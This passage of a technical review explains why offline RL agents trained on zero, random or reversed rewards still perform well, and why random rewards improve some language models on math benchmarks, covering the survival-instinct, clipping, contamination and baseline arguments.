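This is the objective of behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation, in which the agent learns to copy the recorded policy. The agent's performance therefore depends on how good that policy was. With zero reward, other offline algorithms are not identical to imitation, but many behave similarly because they keep the agent close to the recorded actions.

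A constant reward has the same effect if all recordings go on equally long, but if some end early, the returns differ. Suppose the reward is 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$, and one action led to 100 more steps and another to 20. Their returns are 63.4 and 18.2, and with $\beta = 20$ the first action gets almost ten times the weight of the second. Shin and colleagues point out that the end of an episode then gives the agent information about the task, just as it does for Atari agents rewarded only for staying alive.

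Their scores fit this well, although they don't discuss them in these terms. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, and the constant reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. In HalfCheetah, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, the constant reward won on only three of five. On Hopper-Random, the most striking case, an agent that imitated the random recordings scored 29.1, one with a constant reward scored 129.8, and one with the true reward scored 123.3. With three seeds the last two scores are indistinguishable, so AWR seems to have gained as much from the episode lengths as it could from the true reward.

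### Pessimism and the survival instinct

Imitation can't explain an agent that does better than the policy that produced the recordings. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) reported many such agents in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on D4RL and on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They used each dataset with its true reward and with three wrong ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

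When trained on these wrong rewards in Hopper, an algorithm called ATAC often clearly outperformed both the recorded policy and an imitator, and sometimes outperformed ATAC trained on the true reward. The agents also stayed upright for longer. This is surprising for the reversed reward, which would encourage an agent learning by trial and error to fall over at once.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism, a standard feature of offline algorithms. An offline agent can't try actions that are missing from the recordings, so it can't find out when it has overestimated their value. Offline algorithms therefore assume that unfamiliar actions turn out badly. One of them, PEVI, subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action that appears $n$ times in the data, so an action recorded once gets ten times the penalty of one recorded 100 times. If all the rewards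 are zero, only pessimism guides the agent, and it learns to stay in situations covered by the recordings for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct.

In a small grid example, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Each recording ended when the agent touched lava or time ran out. An agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest recordings were the successful ones. PEVI treats whatever would follow the end of a short recording as unknown and avoids it. It learned the same successful policy with each of the three wrong rewards, while an agent trained to imitate the recordings failed.

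In formal terms, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^{\pi} \le 0.$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under the wrong reward $\tilde r$, and $V_c^{\pi}$ is its total cost, with a cost of 1 each time it does something that never occurs in the data. The constraint rules out every policy that leaves the data, so the wrong reward only affects which of the remaining policies is chosen. If all of those are good, a wrong choice does little harm. Li and colleagues call such a dataset positively biased. Their proof also assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy would do.

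This differs from the effect that Shin and colleagues describe, because the learner doesn't need to see episodes end. For the wrong-reward runs in Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walker, Li and colleagues removed the final transitions from the data. The agents could still learn to stay upright, because the recordings contained no examples of what happens after a fall. Without the final transitions, the random reward, which averages 0.5 per step, could not encourage survival in the usual way.

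### Where the recordings stop helping

The D4RL experiments used ten seeds per setting and 50 test episodes per seed. The results depended heavily on what the recordings had in common.

| Recordings | Typical feature | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper random and medium, Walker2d medium | Longer recordings have higher scores | The two most pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally did well |
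| Expert data | Nearly all behavior is good | All five algorithms reached expert level in Walker2d and HalfCheetah |
| Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay | Many policies of different quality | Generally worse than with the true reward |
| HalfCheetah, other than expert | All recordings are equally long | Mostly no better than imitation |

(Li and colleagues also report that one algorithm, CQL, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every Walker2d dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the second row.)

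The HalfCheetah results help interpret the 2.5% degradation that Shin and colleagues found on the medium dataset. That dataset has no short recordings, so length can't indicate quality, and a survival instinct only brings the agent up to the level of the recorded policy. AWR with the true reward did not do much better. On HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert, which mixes recordings of very different quality, performance fell as the reward became less like the true one.

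In the 15 Meta-World tasks, each dataset contained ten recordings of a scripted controller and 100 of it with random noise added to its movements. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded about as often as an imitator, or more often, on goals that did not appear in the data. However, the recordings contained a strong hint. Successful ones included a signal that the task was over, which the algorithms treat as if the recording continued forever, while failed ones timed out after 500 steps. The experimenters had to know what counted as success to label the data this way.

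Li and colleagues suggest estimating a dataset's bias by training on all three wrong rewards and taking the lowest resulting score. If $\hat J^\star$ is the best achievable score and $J_{\min}$ is that lowest score, the estimate is

$$\frac{\hat J^\star}{\max(\hat J^\star - J_{\min},\ 0)}.$$

If the best score is 100, the bias is 2 when the lowest score is 50, 5 when it is 80, and infinite when it is 100. ATAC's bias was infinite on the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d. This test is stricter than the one Shin and colleagues used, because a reversed reward pushes the agent toward worse behavior, while a zero reward only gives it no information.

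When the reward is poor, a larger and more varied dataset can make the agent perform worse, because it gives the agent more ways to stay within the data. Li and colleagues note that this goes against the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible. They also warn that recordings can be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right behavior.

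### How offline learning differs from online learning

Li and colleagues describe offline learning as "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. They contrast this with online learning, in which the agent collects its own experience by acting. An online agent can reach unfamiliar situations and learn which behavior is rewarded there, so the reward has to rank good and bad behavior correctly everywhere the agent might go. An offline agent needs a correct ranking only among the policies that stay within its data.

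For reversed rewards, this contrast seems right. In Breakout, an online agent would learn to miss the ball, but a pessimistic offline agent trained on recordings of good players might well keep returning it. For uninformative rewards, the difference is smaller than Li and colleagues suggest. Online Atari agents have also scored well with a constant reward when the game's rules and the end-of-episode signal happened to favor good play. In offline learning, the recordings can favor good play even if the game's rules don't.

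Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to show how much of its performance comes from the reward and how much from the data. This is the offline counterpart of the five-arm control for Atari, and it is easier to run because it doesn't require collecting new experience.

### Random rewards for language models

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than an Atari agent does. In the usual setup for mathematics, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. GRPO, a relative of PPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, -1, 1 and -1, and the update makes the first and third answers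 more likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers by coin toss instead of by correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized for mathematics, which solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 before training.

| Reward for an answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
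| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| It contains a result in the required format | 13.8 |

The true reward therefore added only 7.7 points more than the coin toss. Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also worked, but a probability of 0 changed nothing. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a constant reward can't help here as it does in Breakout.

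Most of the missing information came from the model's earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It solved 60.9% of the problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with coin-toss rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two success rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. Telling the model to start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without further training.

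Rewards assigned by coin toss barely improved Llama and OLMo2 models, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues warn against testing new rewards on Qwen models alone, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with spurious rewards as a standard control.

### Clipping, memorized answers and weak baselines

Rewards assigned by coin toss favor no answer on average, so something else must make the model prefer what it already does well. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the limit on policy changes that GRPO takes from PPO. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012, so choices the model already favors have more room to grow. Without clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, although some runs still improved by chance.

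Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too weak to teach the model anything useful. In their account, clipping only makes the model more certain of its answers, which may or may not help. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. They suggest that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

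Another objection is that the model may have seen the test before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8%. To avoid this problem, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, but random ones brought marginal and unstable gains at best. Shao and colleagues also found a clear advantage for the true reward on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, where the other rewards changed the score by between -0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces memorized answers to particular parts of the network, and adjusting those parts could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems.

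Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardized evaluations, and argue that some of the reported gains start from baselines that are too low. This is plausible, since the single-sentence Python prompt was enough to gain 15 of the 21.4 points.

### What the starting model and the prompt contribute

*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) helps to narrow it down. The study used OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. The researchers trained these versions on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. Each run lasted 500 steps and used either correct rewards or rewards decided by coin toss.

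An early version of the model, trained on 34 billion tokens (words or word fragments), gained almost nothing from either reward. At the end of the main training phase, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, but coin-toss rewards raised it by only 4.3. The next phase uses a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of this phase, accuracy started at 13.5%, and coin-toss rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. Most of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

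Random rewards can produce large improvements in such a model, but they don't do so reliably. Across the 12 versions from the later phase, the average effect of coin-toss rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it was above 10 points for only three of them.

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its answers, Mao and colleagues had two versions of the model learn from the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the main training phase, and the other came after training on another 5 billion words or word fragments. They repeated the experiment 16 times for each source of answers.

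| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier model | Average gain, later model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later model | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later model gained more from both sets of answers. The number of wrong answers that happened to get a reward was the same for both models, so it can't explain this difference. It may still explain why both models gained more from the later model's answers, as Chen and colleagues would expect.

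The prompt also matters. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random words and symbols and again rewarded the answers at random. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, all the scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The 68.5% overstates the method's success, because researchers need the correct answers to identify the best run. But selection alone doesn't explain the gain, since there were also 32 runs without the instruction and none improved much.

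Mao and colleagues also prove that independent coin tosses carry no information about which answers are correct. The model's gains must therefore have come from what it learned in earlier training, which the instruction helped to bring out. They leave open whether the model gained new abilities or only became more reliable at producing answers it could already find.
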